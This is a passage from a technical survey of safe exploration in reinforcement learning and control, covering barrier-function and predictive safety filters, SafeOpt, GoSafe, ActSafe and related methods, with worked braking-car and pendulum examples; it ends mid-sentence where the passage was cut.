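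*On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) presents a class of systems that can be easy to identify, because noise excites every part of their motion, yet the number of samples needed to stabilise them still grows exponentially with n. Evidently, a model can be accurate by ordinary standards and still be too coarse for designing a controller.

Starting without a stabilising controller also increases regret, the performance a learning controller loses compared with one designed with full knowledge of the system. In *Reinforcement Learning with Fast Stabilization in Linear Dynamical Systems* (2020), the regret bound has two parts. The first comes from extra exploration at the beginning and is exponential in the system's dimension, but doesn't grow with the running time. The second grows with the square root of the running time and polynomially with the dimension. *Learning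 to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* also cites a 2021 result by Chen and Hazan that an exponential start-up regret is unavoidable in general. A first controller that stabilises the system is therefore valuable even if it performs poorly.

These results concern sample counts and costs in systems without constraints. When a system has constraints, a deviation can't be allowed to grow 38-fold while the controller learns. Methods that start without a safe controller therefore need an extra assumption that rules out such growth.

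### Choosing where each trial starts

If the experimenter can reset the system, each trial can end before the state diverges. Ahmadi and colleagues study a system xₖ₊₁ = A xₖ whose matrix A is unknown but lies within known bounds. The experimenter applies no control and only chooses each trial's starting state. A starting state is one-step safe if the next state lies in the safety region for every plausible A. When the safety region and the set of plausible matrices both have flat faces, a linear program can find exactly which one-step safe state minimises a given linear objective.

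After each trial, the algorithm discards the candidate matrices that don't fit the result, which usually makes more starting states safe. It needs n linearly independent starting states to find the unknown matrix A by solving linear equations. If the lowest-cost safe state is a linear combination of those already used, the algorithm shifts it slightly towards a safe state that isn't. If no such state exists, safe learning is impossible, and the algorithm reports this. Otherwise it finishes within n trials, which is no more than a method that ignores safety generally needs.

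An example with two state variables shows why the experimenter should choose each start only after seeing the previous result. The safety region allows values from 1 to 3 for both variables. The diagonal entries of A lie between 1 and 2, and the off-diagonal entries between 0 and 1. At first, the only safe start is (1, 1), because if either variable were larger, some A within these ranges would carry the state past 3.

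Suppose the trial from (1, 1) leads to (1, 2). The entries in the first row of A must then add to 1, which is possible only if they are 1 and 0. The entries in the second row add to 2, but several combinations remain possible. Starting at (1, 1.5) is now safe, since the first variable will stay at 1 and the second will land between 2.5 and 3. If the second lands at 2.5, both entries in the second row are 1 and A is fully known. A plan made in advance could have used only (1, 1), and repeating that trial would have revealed nothing new.

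The safety proof covers one step, after which the experimenter has to stop the system and put it in the next starting state. This may be practical on a laboratory rig, but not with a car approaching a wall. Ahmadi and colleagues also treat trials of unlimited length, where a single trial is usually enough, but they then assume that the system is stable under every plausible A, which amounts to having a stabilising controller already.

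### Using the last instant of motion

Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, do without both resets and a stabilising first policy. They consider systems in continuous time,

ẋ = f(x) + g(x) u

where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, f is completely unknown and g describes the effect of the inputs. They first prove that a controller can't guarantee safety from the current state alone. At the edge of the safe set, an unknown f might push the state outwards harder than the chosen action pushes it back.

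Any history, however short, lets the controller choose a correction without learning f. Just before the decision, the state was changing at the rate f(x) + g(x) u_last, where u_last is the previous action. The controller can measure this rate, which already includes the effect of f. A new action u changes the rate by g(x)(u − u_last), which does not depend on f.

Suppose a machine drifts towards its limit at 3 m/s, and each unit of input changes its speed by between 1 and 2 m/s. A correction of 3.5 units changes the speed by 3.5 to 7 m/s, so the machine then moves away from the limit at 0.5 to 4 m/s, whatever caused the drift.

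Instead of a safe controller, the engineer thus needs knowledge of g, namely the directions in which the inputs push the state and bounds on how strongly they push. Ray and colleagues argue that the engineer can often learn this from the mechanics of the system. For example, turning the steering wheel left makes a vehicle turn left. But their proof also requires the inputs to push the state in every direction independently, so there must be at least as many inputs as state variables. The braking car does not meet this requirement, because its state consists of distance and speed, and the brakes affect distance only through speed. In linear theory, systems that meet it have a controllability index of one and are the easy ones to stabilise.

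The theorem also assumes exact measurements and sets no upper limit on the correction. When the method runs inside a reinforcement-learning algorithm that acts at fixed intervals, the guarantee holds only in the limit as the interval goes to zero. In a simulation of a vehicle with four state variables, the combination had no violations during training and learned about as fast as two standard learning algorithms, which both had violations.

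### Trying actions when the filter finds none

*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* assumes no knowledge of how the inputs affect the system. Its filter accepts an action only if the action is safe in the worst case within a Gaussian process's error band. With almost no data, the band is so wide that often no action passes. The method then runs an experiment, where other methods would need a backup controller.

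The method relies on a known control barrier function h. At each state, h has to change at a rate of at least r, which depends on how close the state is to the edge of the safe set. The proof assumes that each state has an action, not known in advance, that achieves r + ε for a known margin ε. When the filter finds no acceptable action, the controller applies the one whose band has the highest upper limit, because that action might be the best for safety. It holds this action for a short interval, measures the result and updates the model. This resembles strategies for bandit problems, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them.

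Each experiment is certain to be informative. The top of the chosen action's band is at least r + ε, because some action achieves that rate and no other action's band has a higher top. The bottom is at most r + ε/2, because otherwise the filter would have accepted the action. The band is therefore at least ε/2 wide, and a measurement there narrows it. For most common kernels, only a limited number of these experiments can occur before the filter has an acceptable action everywhere in the safe set.

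The experiments have to finish before the system reaches the edge. Suppose the method may need 200 of them, the system has 1 m of room and it can approach the edge at up to 20 m/s. Each experiment can then use up at most 5 mm, so it may last no longer than 0.25 milliseconds. (The published theorem prints its condition on the interval the wrong way round, as a minimum, but the proof needs a maximum.)

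The paper's simulations used an interval of 0.01 milliseconds, or 100,000 decisions per second. A car with cruise control needed about 6 seconds of intermittent experiments before the filter always had a solution, and a drone needed about 2 seconds. Both stayed safe, but the drone's thrust limit was very generous, allowing accelerations of up to about 1,500 times that of gravity. In further tests with 100 simulations per setting, failures appeared at lower sampling rates, though fewer than with random actions.

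With a fast computer and fast sensors, the method can thus work without a known safe controller, but it still needs a known safe set. The barrier function has to be valid for the true dynamics, so to use the method on the braking car, an engineer would have to return to worst-case design and define the safe set for the weakest plausible brakes.

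## Exploring with a safety filter

Exploration can be unsafe even when the first controller is safe, because the learning algorithm has to try actions that this controller would never choose. A safety filter lets the algorithm propose any action, including a random one, so engineers can use learning algorithms that have no safety guarantee of their own.

At each step, the algorithm reads the state and proposes an action. The filter uses a model to test whether the machine could still be kept safe after that action. If the action passes, the machine carries it out unchanged. Otherwise the filter substitutes either the nearest action that passes or a backup controller's action. The algorithm then receives the new state and the reward, and should also receive the action the machine took. If the filter cuts a request for 5 m/s to 2 m/s and the algorithm records the result as the outcome of 5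 m/s, the algorithm learns a false model of the machine. Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, store the executed action in their training data.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares filters by the set of states in which each leaves the learning controller's proposed action unchanged. If two filters give the same guarantee, the one with the larger set interferes less with learning.

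### Control barrier functions

With a control barrier function h, which is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it, the filter permits an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −α h

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Deep inside the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, h is zero and may not fall at all, so the system can't cross. Controllers that work in steps use the condition h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − α) h(xₖ), with α between 0 and 1, which lets h lose at most a fraction α of its value per step.

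In many machines the action enters the dynamics linearly, as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. The condition is then a linear inequality in u,

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α h(x) ≥ 0

and the filter looks for the permitted action nearest to the proposal uₚ:

minimise ‖u − uₚ‖² over all u that satisfy the inequality and the actuator limits.

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Standard software can usually solve it quickly enough for the filter to run at every step.

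If a robot's action is its speed v towards a wall at distance d, we can set h = d. The distance shrinks at the rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ αd. With α = 1 per second and d = 2 m, the limit is 2 m/s. The filter leaves a command of 1.5 m/s unchanged and reduces a command of 5 m/s to 2 m/s. If the algorithm keeps commanding 5 m/s, the distance falls to 0.74 m after one second and 0.10 m after three, but never reaches zero.

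Now suppose the motor may run up to 20% faster than commanded. A command v can produce a speed of 1.2v, so the limit must fall to 2/1.2 = 1.67 m/s. A robot that kept the old limit would break the barrier condition but would not hit the wall, because the error shrinks with the speed. A constant error is more dangerous. If the motor adds 0.2 m/s to every command, a robot using the old limit hits the wall after 2.4 seconds. The limit must then be αd − 0.2, so the robot must command a slow retreat when it is within 20 cm of the wall.

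### Barriers that ignore actuator limits

The robot in this example can change its speed instantly, but a car can't. Suppose a car that brakes at 6.25 m/s² follows the same rule, v ≤ αd with α = 1. At 50 m from the wall the rule permits 50 m/s, but the car needs 200 m to stop from that speed. The limit αd falls at the rate αv as the car approaches, so a car driving at the limit has to decelerate at αv to stay within it. At 50 m/s this is 50 m/s², eight times what the brakes can deliver.

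The rule works from 50 m only if α is at most about 0.35 per second. The car may then enter at 17.7 m/s, well below the 25 m/s that its brakes allow. An engineer can tell from the logs that a barrier ignores actuator limits if h falls faster than the condition allows while the filter is commanding full braking, or if the quadratic program has no solution.

### Predictive filters and recursive feasibility

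A predictive filter accepts a proposed action only if a backup plan would still exist afterwards, and it needs no formula for the barrier. The simplest version is model predictive shielding, which simulates the proposed action for one time interval and then the backup controller for a fixed period. If the simulated path stays within the constraints and ends in a known safe set, the machine carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

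Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s, 80 m from the wall, and the engineer trusts its brakes to deliver 4 m/s². The learning algorithm outputs a command to accelerate at 3 m/s² for half a second. This would bring the car to 21.5 m/s at 69.6 m from the wall, where it would need 57.8 m to stop, so the filter allows it. The algorithm then outputs the same command again. This would bring the car to 23 m/s at 58.5 m from the wall, where it would need 66.1 m to stop, so the filter blocks the command and applies the brakes. The car stops almost 12 m from the wall, because the filter had already checked this braking manoeuvre before it allowed the first command.

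Model predictive safety certification replaces the yes-or-no test with an optimisation. It searches for a plan of N actions v₀, v₁, …, vₙ₋₁ (here n stands for N) that

- keeps v₀ as close as possible to the proposal,
- respects all constraints at every predicted step, and
- ends in a terminal set where a known controller can keep the system safe.

The machine applies v₀, and the filter plans again at the next step. For the second request above, if every plan must brake fully after its first half-second, the nearest permitted action is accelerating at 0.39 m/s² rather than emergency braking.

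The same construction gives recursive feasibility. If the filter has a valid plan now, then after one step the remaining N − 1 actions still lead into the terminal set, where the known controller can supply one more action. So the filter has a valid plan at the next step and, by induction, at every later step. This argument holds only if the machine follows the prediction. If the machine may deviate, the filter has to plan with a tube, a region around the predicted path that contains every path the machine could take, and keep the whole tube within the constraints.

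The term shielding is also used for filters on systems with discrete states. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) explains that engineers can write the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or never happen, and an algorithm then constructs the shield. Constructing the shield also requires some prior model of the system.

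### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes the safe set directly, before the machine runs. For each state, it computes the smallest safety margin that would occur if the controller chose the best possible actions from there on. The states where this margin is non-negative form the viability kernel. A filter can then pass every proposed action unchanged until the system reaches the edge of this set, where it applies the best action instead.

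The standard calculation solves a partial differential equation on a grid. With 100 grid values per state variable, a system with three variables needs a million grid points, and one with ten needs 10²⁰. A predictive filter avoids the grid because it only follows paths that start from the current state. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026), the computation for the most demanding part of the prediction grows with the cube of the number of state variables, so going from three to ten multiplies it by about 37.

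| Method | What the engineer supplies | Work at each step | Growth with the number of state variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | A barrier valid for the real actuators, and a model of how actions change it | One small quadratic program | Cheap to run, but a valid barrier becomes hard to find |
| Predictive filter | A backup controller, a terminal safe set and a model that is accurate over many steps | Simulating or optimising a plan | Often roughly cubic |
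| Reachability analysis | A model with error bounds for the whole state space | Looking up a stored value | Exponential, before the machine runs |

Backup control barrier functions combine the first two methods. The filter simulates the backup controller from the current state and uses the smallest safety margin along that path as the value of h. For the car, the backup is full braking and the smallest margin is the distance left when it stops, d − v²/(2θ). The barrier therefore describes exactly the largest invariant set from the first section, without anyone having to guess a formula. The condition can always be met within the actuator limits, because the backup controller's action always satisfies it.

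### Caution that comes from the backup

These filters test whether the backup controller could rescue the system, so they can reject proposals that would have been safe. Suppose the car can brake at 6.25 m/s² and is travelling at 20 m/s with 50 m left to stop. It could stop with 18 m to spare, but with α = 1 the backup barrier requires it to brake at 0.6 m/s² or more. With α = 2 the barrier would allow an acceleration of 5 m/s².

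Kim and colleagues show that this can keep a robot from reaching its goal. They simulated a robot in a narrow hallway with a side pocket. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly came through at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The backup controller drove the robot into the pocket. With model predictive shielding or a backup barrier function, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached its goal. A third filter, gatekeeper, checks many possible times for switching to the backup instead of only the next interval. With gatekeeper, the robot retreated once, left after the obstacle had passed and reached the goal.

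Gatekeeper left the proposed action unchanged in 87.5% of steps, compared with 55.3% for shielding and 28.8% for the backup barrier. Kim and colleagues also prove that gatekeeper accepts every proposal that shielding accepts, provided both use the same backup and safety test. The extra simulations took 10.9 milliseconds per decision, or 1.3 when run in parallel, about the same as shielding.

This advantage may be smaller during exploration. Gatekeeper has to simulate the proposing policy up to 10 seconds ahead, which works for a fixed policy. An algorithm that adds random actions at every step would have to draw them in advance, or the simulated future would not match the real one.

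### Learning a better backup controller

The other way to reduce caution is to improve the backup. Yun and colleagues start from a small region around a resting state or steady motion, where a simple linear controller is provably safe. They then train a second controller in simulation to bring the system into this region from as far away as possible. This controller scores βᴺ (0 < β < 1) if the system arrives safely after N steps and zero if it violates a constraint first, so training favours fast, safe recoveries.

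The filter simulates this trained backup controller afresh from each state, so nobody has to prove that it works. A poor backup only makes the permitted region smaller. The quadratic program is the last layer of the policy network, so the learning algorithm can account for the filter's corrections during training.

The hardest test used a simulated drone with ten state variables. Its target path was a vertical loop that rose to 3.5 m, above a ceiling at 3 m. With the learned backup, all 10,000 evaluation episodes from ten training runs were safe. The typical position error was 0.59 m, compared with 1.34 m for the same filter with a hand-designed backup and 1.99 m for model predictive shielding. A conventional barrier function was also safe, but its error was 3.71 m because its condition could use only the drone's thrust, not its rotation. The learned backup rescued the drone from 69% of tested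 states near the ceiling, compared with 36% for the hand-designed one.

Adding two walls raised the number of inequalities in the quadratic program from 110 to 312, but the time per decision rose only from 0.62 to 0.82 milliseconds. When Yun and colleagues attached the filter to a policy trained without it, the drone was still safe, but its tracking errors were 41–45% larger than those of a policy trained with the filter. The guarantee requires known, deterministic dynamics, and the tests did not include hardware.

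Rabiee and Safari (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, train the backup controller while the system is running. They start with several hand-designed backups, each with its own small safe region, and add a neural network as another. A state counts as safe if at least one backup can recover the system from it, so adding an untrained network cannot shrink the permitted region, though it expands it little or not at all. The filter already simulates the network's recoveries at every step, and the network trains on these simulations, so its mistakes happen in simulation rather than on the machine.

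Rabiee and Safari tested their method only on a simulated pendulum with a torque limit. The best position for the pendulum's task lay outside the region that the two hand-designed backups could protect, but after 100 episodes of training the protected region had grown to include it. The pendulum violated no constraints during training, whereas a standard learning algorithm without a filter violated them repeatedly. The filter checks each simulated recovery only at separate instants, so the proof adds a margin for what could happen between checks. If the checks are 0.1 s apart and the distance to an obstacle can change by up to 2 m/s, this margin is 0.1 m. The method also requires exact knowledge of the dynamics.

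### Filters that use a learned model

When the dynamics are unknown, the filter has to use a model learned from data and allow for the model's errors. *CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trains an ensemble of neural networks on a million recorded steps before any exploration. Each network predicts the next state and estimates the noise in its prediction. The filter averages the predictions and the noise estimates, and requires the barrier condition to hold with a margin of several noise widths.

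In tests on three simulated walking robots with speed limits, the method had fewer violations than algorithms that only limit the expected total, but it still had some. The violations were counted in evaluation episodes after each training update, so the counts don't measure how safe exploration was.

As printed, the formula subtracts the margin from the predicted state. This is cautious for a distance to a wall, where low values are dangerous, but it makes an action look safer than it is when the state is a speed with an upper limit. Subtracting the margin from h instead would avoid this problem. The margin also ignores disagreement between the networks. Suppose one network predicts a speed of 1 m/s and another 3 m/s, each with a noise width of 0.1 m/s. The filter then uses a mean of 2 m/s and a noise width of 0.1 m/s, although the predictions differ by 2 m/s. The margin is therefore least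 reliable where data are scarce, since the networks tend to disagree most there.

Gronauer and colleagues handle disagreement more cautiously in their system, X-MPSC. Each of five networks predicts its own tube, and a plan is valid only if every tube stays within the constraints and ends in the terminal set. In the example above, the plan would have to be safe at both 1 m/s and 3 m/s. A simple stabilising controller collects the first data. 8,000 samples were enough, which is less than three minutes of operation at 50 samples per second.

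In four simulated tasks, X-MPSC generally had fewer violations than five other learning methods. Adding a rough physical model, with parameters 20% off, cut violations by about another factor of ten, leaving none on the pendulum and almost none on a drone with twelve state variables. Gronauer and colleagues report that computing time grows with the cube of the planning horizon, so planning twice as far ahead takes about eight times as long. They kept the networks to at most 20 neurons per hidden layer and had not yet run the method on a real robot.

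X-MPSC's argument for recursive feasibility also depends on the terminal set being safe, but the method only estimates this set. It collects all states in which the solver found a plan and adds everything between them. The system may never have visited some of these states, and the plans relied on the learned model. The estimate lags a few training rounds behind the newest data, which reduced violations in tests but does not prove that the set is safe.

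### Signs that a filter is failing

A filter with a learned model can have no action to permit. For X-MPSC, this happened in 0–2% of steps in most tasks, but in up to 39% with a two-jointed robot arm. The system then follows the rest of its previous plan. If the solver is still failing when that plan runs out, the filter turns the hard constraints into penalties. CAPSULE also relaxes its barrier condition, at a penalty, when no action satisfies it.

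The controller in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses a model and a barrier that are both learned from data. After five failed searches for a safe plan, it drops the barrier constraint and maximises the predicted safety margin instead. This happened early in training and became rare later, so the filter was weakest when it was most needed during exploration. The trained policies were safe in all 1,000 test episodes of each task, but this result doesn't apply to training. An engineer who reads a claim of zero violations should also ask how often the filter had no solution.

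An overconfident model is harder to notice, because the filter appears to work normally. Kaypak and colleagues derive how much spare margin the filter needs. If the prediction of the next state is off by at most ε₁, its noise width is too small by at most ε₂, and h changes by at most L per unit of distance, then the barrier condition must hold with at least L(ε₁ + ε₂) to spare. Nobody knows the two errors in advance, but during operation the engineer can count how often the measured state falls outside the predicted band. With a 99% band, this should happen about 100 times in 10,000 steps, and 500 times would mean the filter's margins are too thin. This check only works in states the system has visited.

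Their formal bound on the probability of leaving the safe set is also informative only over short periods. In one test drive, the bound was close to zero over half a second, but over 0.8 and 1 second it rose when the car came near a wall. An earlier bound gave almost no information because it was close to one throughout.

An overly cautious filter causes no violations, but it can stop the learning. Kushwaha and Biron list deadlock among the open problems of barrier filters. If the goal lies behind an obstacle and the algorithm keeps steering straight towards the goal, the nearest permitted action may be to stand still. For the robot at the wall, requests for 3, 4 and 5 m/s at a distance of 2 m all become 2 m/s, so the algorithm can't learn how they differ. After five seconds of such requests, the robot is moving at about 1 cm/s, and its measurements contain almost no information about the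 motor at normal speeds. The engineer would see in the logs that the filter changes most proposals and that the model's error bands no longer shrink.

Gronauer and colleagues found fewer violations with more networks in the ensemble, but larger ensembles are also more likely to rule out safe actions, because a single network that predicts poorly can rule them out.

### Phases covered and premises left open

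The guarantee by Yun and colleagues holds for any policy that proposes actions, including an untrained network at switch-on, so a filter can protect all three phases for as long as it stays in place. But the system has to start in a state from which the backup works, and the filter can't create the first safe region. The filter also needs accurate measurements of the state and a short enough interval between decisions. In tests by Yun and colleagues, a simulated vehicle with model predictive shielding left its lane limits in 2.2% of episodes when the filter ran at fixed intervals, even though its backup had more time to recover than the backup in their own method.

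Recursive feasibility also assumes that the filter uses the same model from one step to the next. Suppose the model predicts that the car brakes at 6 m/s² or more, and the filter lets it drive at 24 m/s, 50 m from the wall. The stopping distance is 48 m. If the engineer then retrains the model and it now predicts 5.5 m/s², the stopping distance becomes 52 m and the filter has no permitted action. Retraining between episodes, with the car parked, avoids losing the plan mid-drive, but it doesn't make the earlier drive safe. The shrinking set of plausible models used by Prajapat and colleagues prevents the problem, because a plan that is safe under every model in the old set is also safe under every model in the new one. A retrained neural ensemble doesn't have this property.

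## Exploring by enlarging the set of actions known to be safe

A safety filter checks actions that another algorithm proposes. The other way to explore safely is to start from an initial set of safe actions, test only actions that are safe under every plausible model, and use each result to certify more actions as safe. Berkenkamp (2019), a dissertation at ETH Zurich, gives the example of a drone that first hovers, which yields some data. It then flies slowly enough to stop in front of any obstacle, and it flies fast only after it has learned how it responds to control inputs.

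### Certifying new settings from tested ones

Sui and colleagues introduced the best-known algorithm of this kind, SafeOpt, in 2015. It tunes a controller with a few adjustable parameters, such as the gains that determine how strongly a drone corrects its errors. Each test is a complete run with one setting a of these parameters, and it gives noisy measurements of performance and of a safety margin g(a), such as the smallest distance to an obstacle. The setting is safe if g(a) ≥ 0.

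In the original version, safety meant a minimum level of performance. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) separated safety from performance, because a controller with high gains can track a path well on average and still overshoot and exceed its input limits.

SafeOpt needs at least one safe setting to start from, and a bound L on how steeply g can change. After each test it computes a lower bound l(a) on the margin from a Gaussian process's error band. It certifies a new setting a′ if some setting a in the safe set satisfies

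l(a) − L · |a − a′| ≥ 0

Suppose the setting 1.0 has a margin of at least 0.5, and L = 2. Moving the setting by 0.25 can reduce the margin by at most 0.5, so every setting from 0.75 to 1.25 is safe. The algorithm may test 1.25. If the margin there is 0.4, the safe range extends to 1.45, and if the margin at 1.45 is 0.2, it extends to 1.55. If the margin keeps falling by 1 per unit beyond 1.45, the true edge is at 1.65, and each further test halves the remaining distance to the edge without crossing it. If the algorithm instead uses lower bounds that lie 0.05 below the true margins, the safe range stops growing at 1.60.

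Within the safe set, SafeOpt considers settings that could still be the best and settings that could certify new ones as safe if the result were good. It tests whichever of these has the widest error band. With probability at least 1 − δ, every test in the sequence is safe and the algorithm comes close to the best setting it can reach safely. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig used their version to tune flight controllers on a real quadrotor, and transferred what it had learned at one flying speed to others.

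The method needs no model of the dynamics. But each test is a full run from the same starting state, and the result doesn't reveal which states along the way were dangerous.

### From settings to states

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to states. It uses a Lyapunov function v, which, like Chakrabarty and colleagues' V, is zero at the resting state and positive everywhere else. If v falls at every step from all states with v(x) ≤ c, these states form a region of attraction, meaning that a system that starts in one of them stays among them and comes to rest.

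A Gaussian process learns the difference between a prior model and the true dynamics, and the method looks for the largest c for which v falls under every plausible model. No computer can check infinitely many states, so it checks a grid and demands a margin:

highest plausible v(next state) < v(x) − L_Δ · τ

Here τ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, and L_Δ limits how quickly the change in v can vary between grid points.

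The rule for experiments is looser. Suppose c = 1 and the system is at a state with v = 0.6. The policy should not choose an action that could raise v to 0.9, but the method may try it as an experiment, because the system stays inside the region and the current policy can bring it back. The method tries the permitted action whose result is most uncertain, measures the result, and then updates the model, the policy and c.

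In a simulation, the method learned to balance a pendulum whose motor is too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The prior model underestimated the mass and ignored friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown but still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell. However, the simulation used an error band of two standard deviations, narrower than the theorem requires, so the confidence level applied to each state separately instead of to all states together.

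*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* by Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), which extends work from 2018, uses a plan instead of a grid. The plan ends in a terminal set, as in a predictive filter. Its tube consists of ellipsoids around the predicted states, large enough to contain the state under every plausible model. As data narrow the error bands, the ellipsoids shrink, so the system can move further from the terminal set and still have a certified way back.

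Koller and colleagues can't prove that the solver will find a new plan at the next step. When the search fails, the controller follows the rest of its last valid plan, as X-MPSC does, and then hands over to the backup controller. Koller and colleagues assume that the terminal set is safe, whereas X-MPSC only estimates its terminal set. This assumption lets them prove safety at all steps jointly with probability at least 1 − δ.

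Koller and colleagues' controller plans the task and the way back to safety together, with the same first action for both, which helps it avoid the deadlock that can trap a filter. Suppose a system at position 0 can move by −1, 0 or +1. The greatest reward is at −1, which is unsafe, and a smaller one is at +1. A filter that picks the safe action nearest to −1 stays at 0 for ever, but their controller moves to +1.

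Both methods are now mainly starting points for later work. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) objects that the 2017 method assumes a simulator that can generate data on demand, so it doesn't suit learning on a running system. It also argues that Koller and colleagues' approach has no guarantee of good final performance and takes a lot of computation to run in real time.

### Crossing an unsafe gap

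SafeOpt can't certify any setting on the far side of an unsafe gap. Suppose the settings between 1.65 and 1.80 are unsafe and those above 1.80 are safe again. If L is valid, the margin at any setting below the gap is at most L times the distance to 1.65, because the margin has to fall to zero there. Certifying 1.80 would require a margin of L times the distance to 1.80, which is larger, so no safe test below the gap can provide it. When it tunes two or more parameters, the algorithm can go around an unsafe area, but only if a strip of safe settings connects the two sides.

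Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) point out in *GoSafe* that separate safe regions occur even in linear systems. SafeOpt keeps one setting for the whole run, whereas GoSafe monitors the state during the run and can intervene, so it can try settings that have not been certified as safe.

GoSafe first runs SafeOpt from the usual starting state. When this yields nothing more, it tests certified combinations of settings and starting states to learn which settings can rescue the system from which states. It then tries settings from anywhere in the search range. If the state reaches the edge of the region from which a rescue is certain, GoSafe switches to a setting that works there and marks the trial as interrupted. An interrupted setting is not necessarily unsafe, so GoSafe may try it again once the rescue region has grown. When a trial finishes without a rescue, its setting joins the safe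 set, and SafeOpt can continue on the far side of the gap.

Baumann and colleagues tuned two gains for a real Furuta pendulum, a pole balanced on a rotating arm. After 20 SafeOpt tests and 100 tests to map the rescue region, GoSafe began to search globally. It had to interrupt most of these trials, but it eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. The pole never fell in any of the runs. A standard optimiser that discourages violations found a similar controller after 28 tests with 10 failures in one run, and after 18 tests with 7 failures in another. In this experiment, reaching the second region safely took more than 100 extra tests.

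GoSafe keeps SafeOpt's assumptions and adds several:

- The controller can measure the whole state, and can do so often enough to switch in time.
- The experimenter can start runs from different states.
- The safety margin also has a slope bound with respect to the starting state.

Even then, GoSafe is guaranteed to find the best setting only if a run with that setting stays in states from which a rescue is possible.

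### Choosing experiments with a model

SafeOpt, GoSafe and their direct successors suit controllers with a few settings. A neural network has thousands or more, and no algorithm can keep a list of the safe combinations. ActSafe, the algorithm by As and colleagues, therefore learns a model of the dynamics and uses it to judge policies. A policy π counts as safe if

max J(π, f) ≤ d, over all plausible models f

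where J is the expected total cost of an episode, for example one unit per collision, and d is the permitted budget.

For a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe ignores task rewards and runs the safe policy that visits the states where its model is most uncertain. Data from those states do the most to expand the set of policies known to stay within the budget. ActSafe then switches to maximising rewards. If an algorithm maximises rewards from the start, its objective does not reward collecting data that would certify a better policy. A greedy version of this kind performed far worse in simulated navigation tasks with rare rewards.

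This test can accept a policy unlike any that has run so far, without a chain of neighbouring policies leading to it, provided the policy stays where the model is accurate. The theoretical analysis does use a neighbour rule, which is extremely strict. For example, with episodes of 100 steps, a cost of at most 1 per step, slope bounds of 1, a noise level of 0.1 and a safe policy one unit below the budget, the rule certifies only policies whose actions differ from the safe policy's by at most about 0.00001. The idealised algorithm is difficult to implement, according to As and colleagues, who use the model directly in practice.

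The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. Because this limits an average, a single run can still exceed the budget. The theorem also guarantees nearly the best performance within the reachable set, but the number of episodes it requires grows at least with the sixth power of their length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by 64 or more.

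With a Gaussian process as its model, ActSafe explored a simulated pendulum and a cart-pole for ten episodes each without any unsafe behaviour. A version that relied on the model's average prediction did behave unsafely, as did an exploration algorithm without safety constraints, although both earned higher rewards afterwards. For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. ActSafe then had far fewer violations than the algorithms they compared it with, but it still had some.

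In the camera tasks, every algorithm also had a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which violations carried no penalty. At 50 steps per second, the warm-up lasts more than an hour, during which something other than the algorithm has to keep the system safe. These results therefore apply only to exploration and do not show how to make initialisation safe.

A more recent method does without a prior model of the dynamics. In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) start with one safe controller for a randomly disturbed system. They run each controller several times to learn how the state spreads out, how likely it is to be safe, and how likely it is to end where the experimenter can reset the system. The next controller must satisfy lower bounds on both probabilities.

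The formula requires the state to be safe with high probability at each instant, so the guarantee holds for each instant separately, not for all instants jointly. The method also needs resets, which rules out processes such as a chemical reaction that can no longer be reversed.

### The equilibrium between the safe zone and the model

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, ask how far exploration can enlarge the set of actions known to be safe. They represent the controller's knowledge as the set of next states that are still possible for each state-action pair. A feasible zone is a set of these pairs, analogous to an invariant set of states. Every state in the zone meets the constraints, and every possible next state has at least one action that forms a pair in the zone with it.

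The zone and the model depend on each other. A more precise model allows a larger zone, and a larger zone supplies data for a more precise model. The algorithm, SEE, alternates between the two:

1. Compute the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. Collect data throughout this zone, and delete all next states that the data rule out.

The measurements determine the next state for each pair inside the zone. There are no measurements outside it, so SEE relies on a bound L on the slope of the dynamics. If a measured pair leads to state s, a pair at distance 1 from it must lead to a state within L of s. Yang and colleagues prove that any method of this kind needs an assumption like this. The largest zone can't grow unless the model improves outside it, and without smoothness, data from inside the zone give no information about the dynamics outside it.

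The lists of possible next states can only shrink and the zone can only grow, so with finitely many states the process must reach an equilibrium. At that point, the zone is the largest that the model permits, and the model is the most precise that data from the zone permit. The zone can still be smaller than the largest truly safe one, because data collected safely may not be enough to show that the remaining states are safe.

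SEE violated no constraints in three simulated tasks. It found the entire safe zone after 8 rounds for a double integrator (a point whose speed the controller adjusts) and 96% after 10 rounds for a unicycle steering round an obstacle, but stopped at 52% after 14 rounds for a pendulum. Yang and colleagues can't say how much of the shortfall was unavoidable, because finding every next state that the slope bound rules out is NP-hard and their faster test misses some of these states.

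All three systems were free of noise, and the experimenter could start each run from any state.

The results on the double integrator depended strongly on L, whose true value is 1.73:

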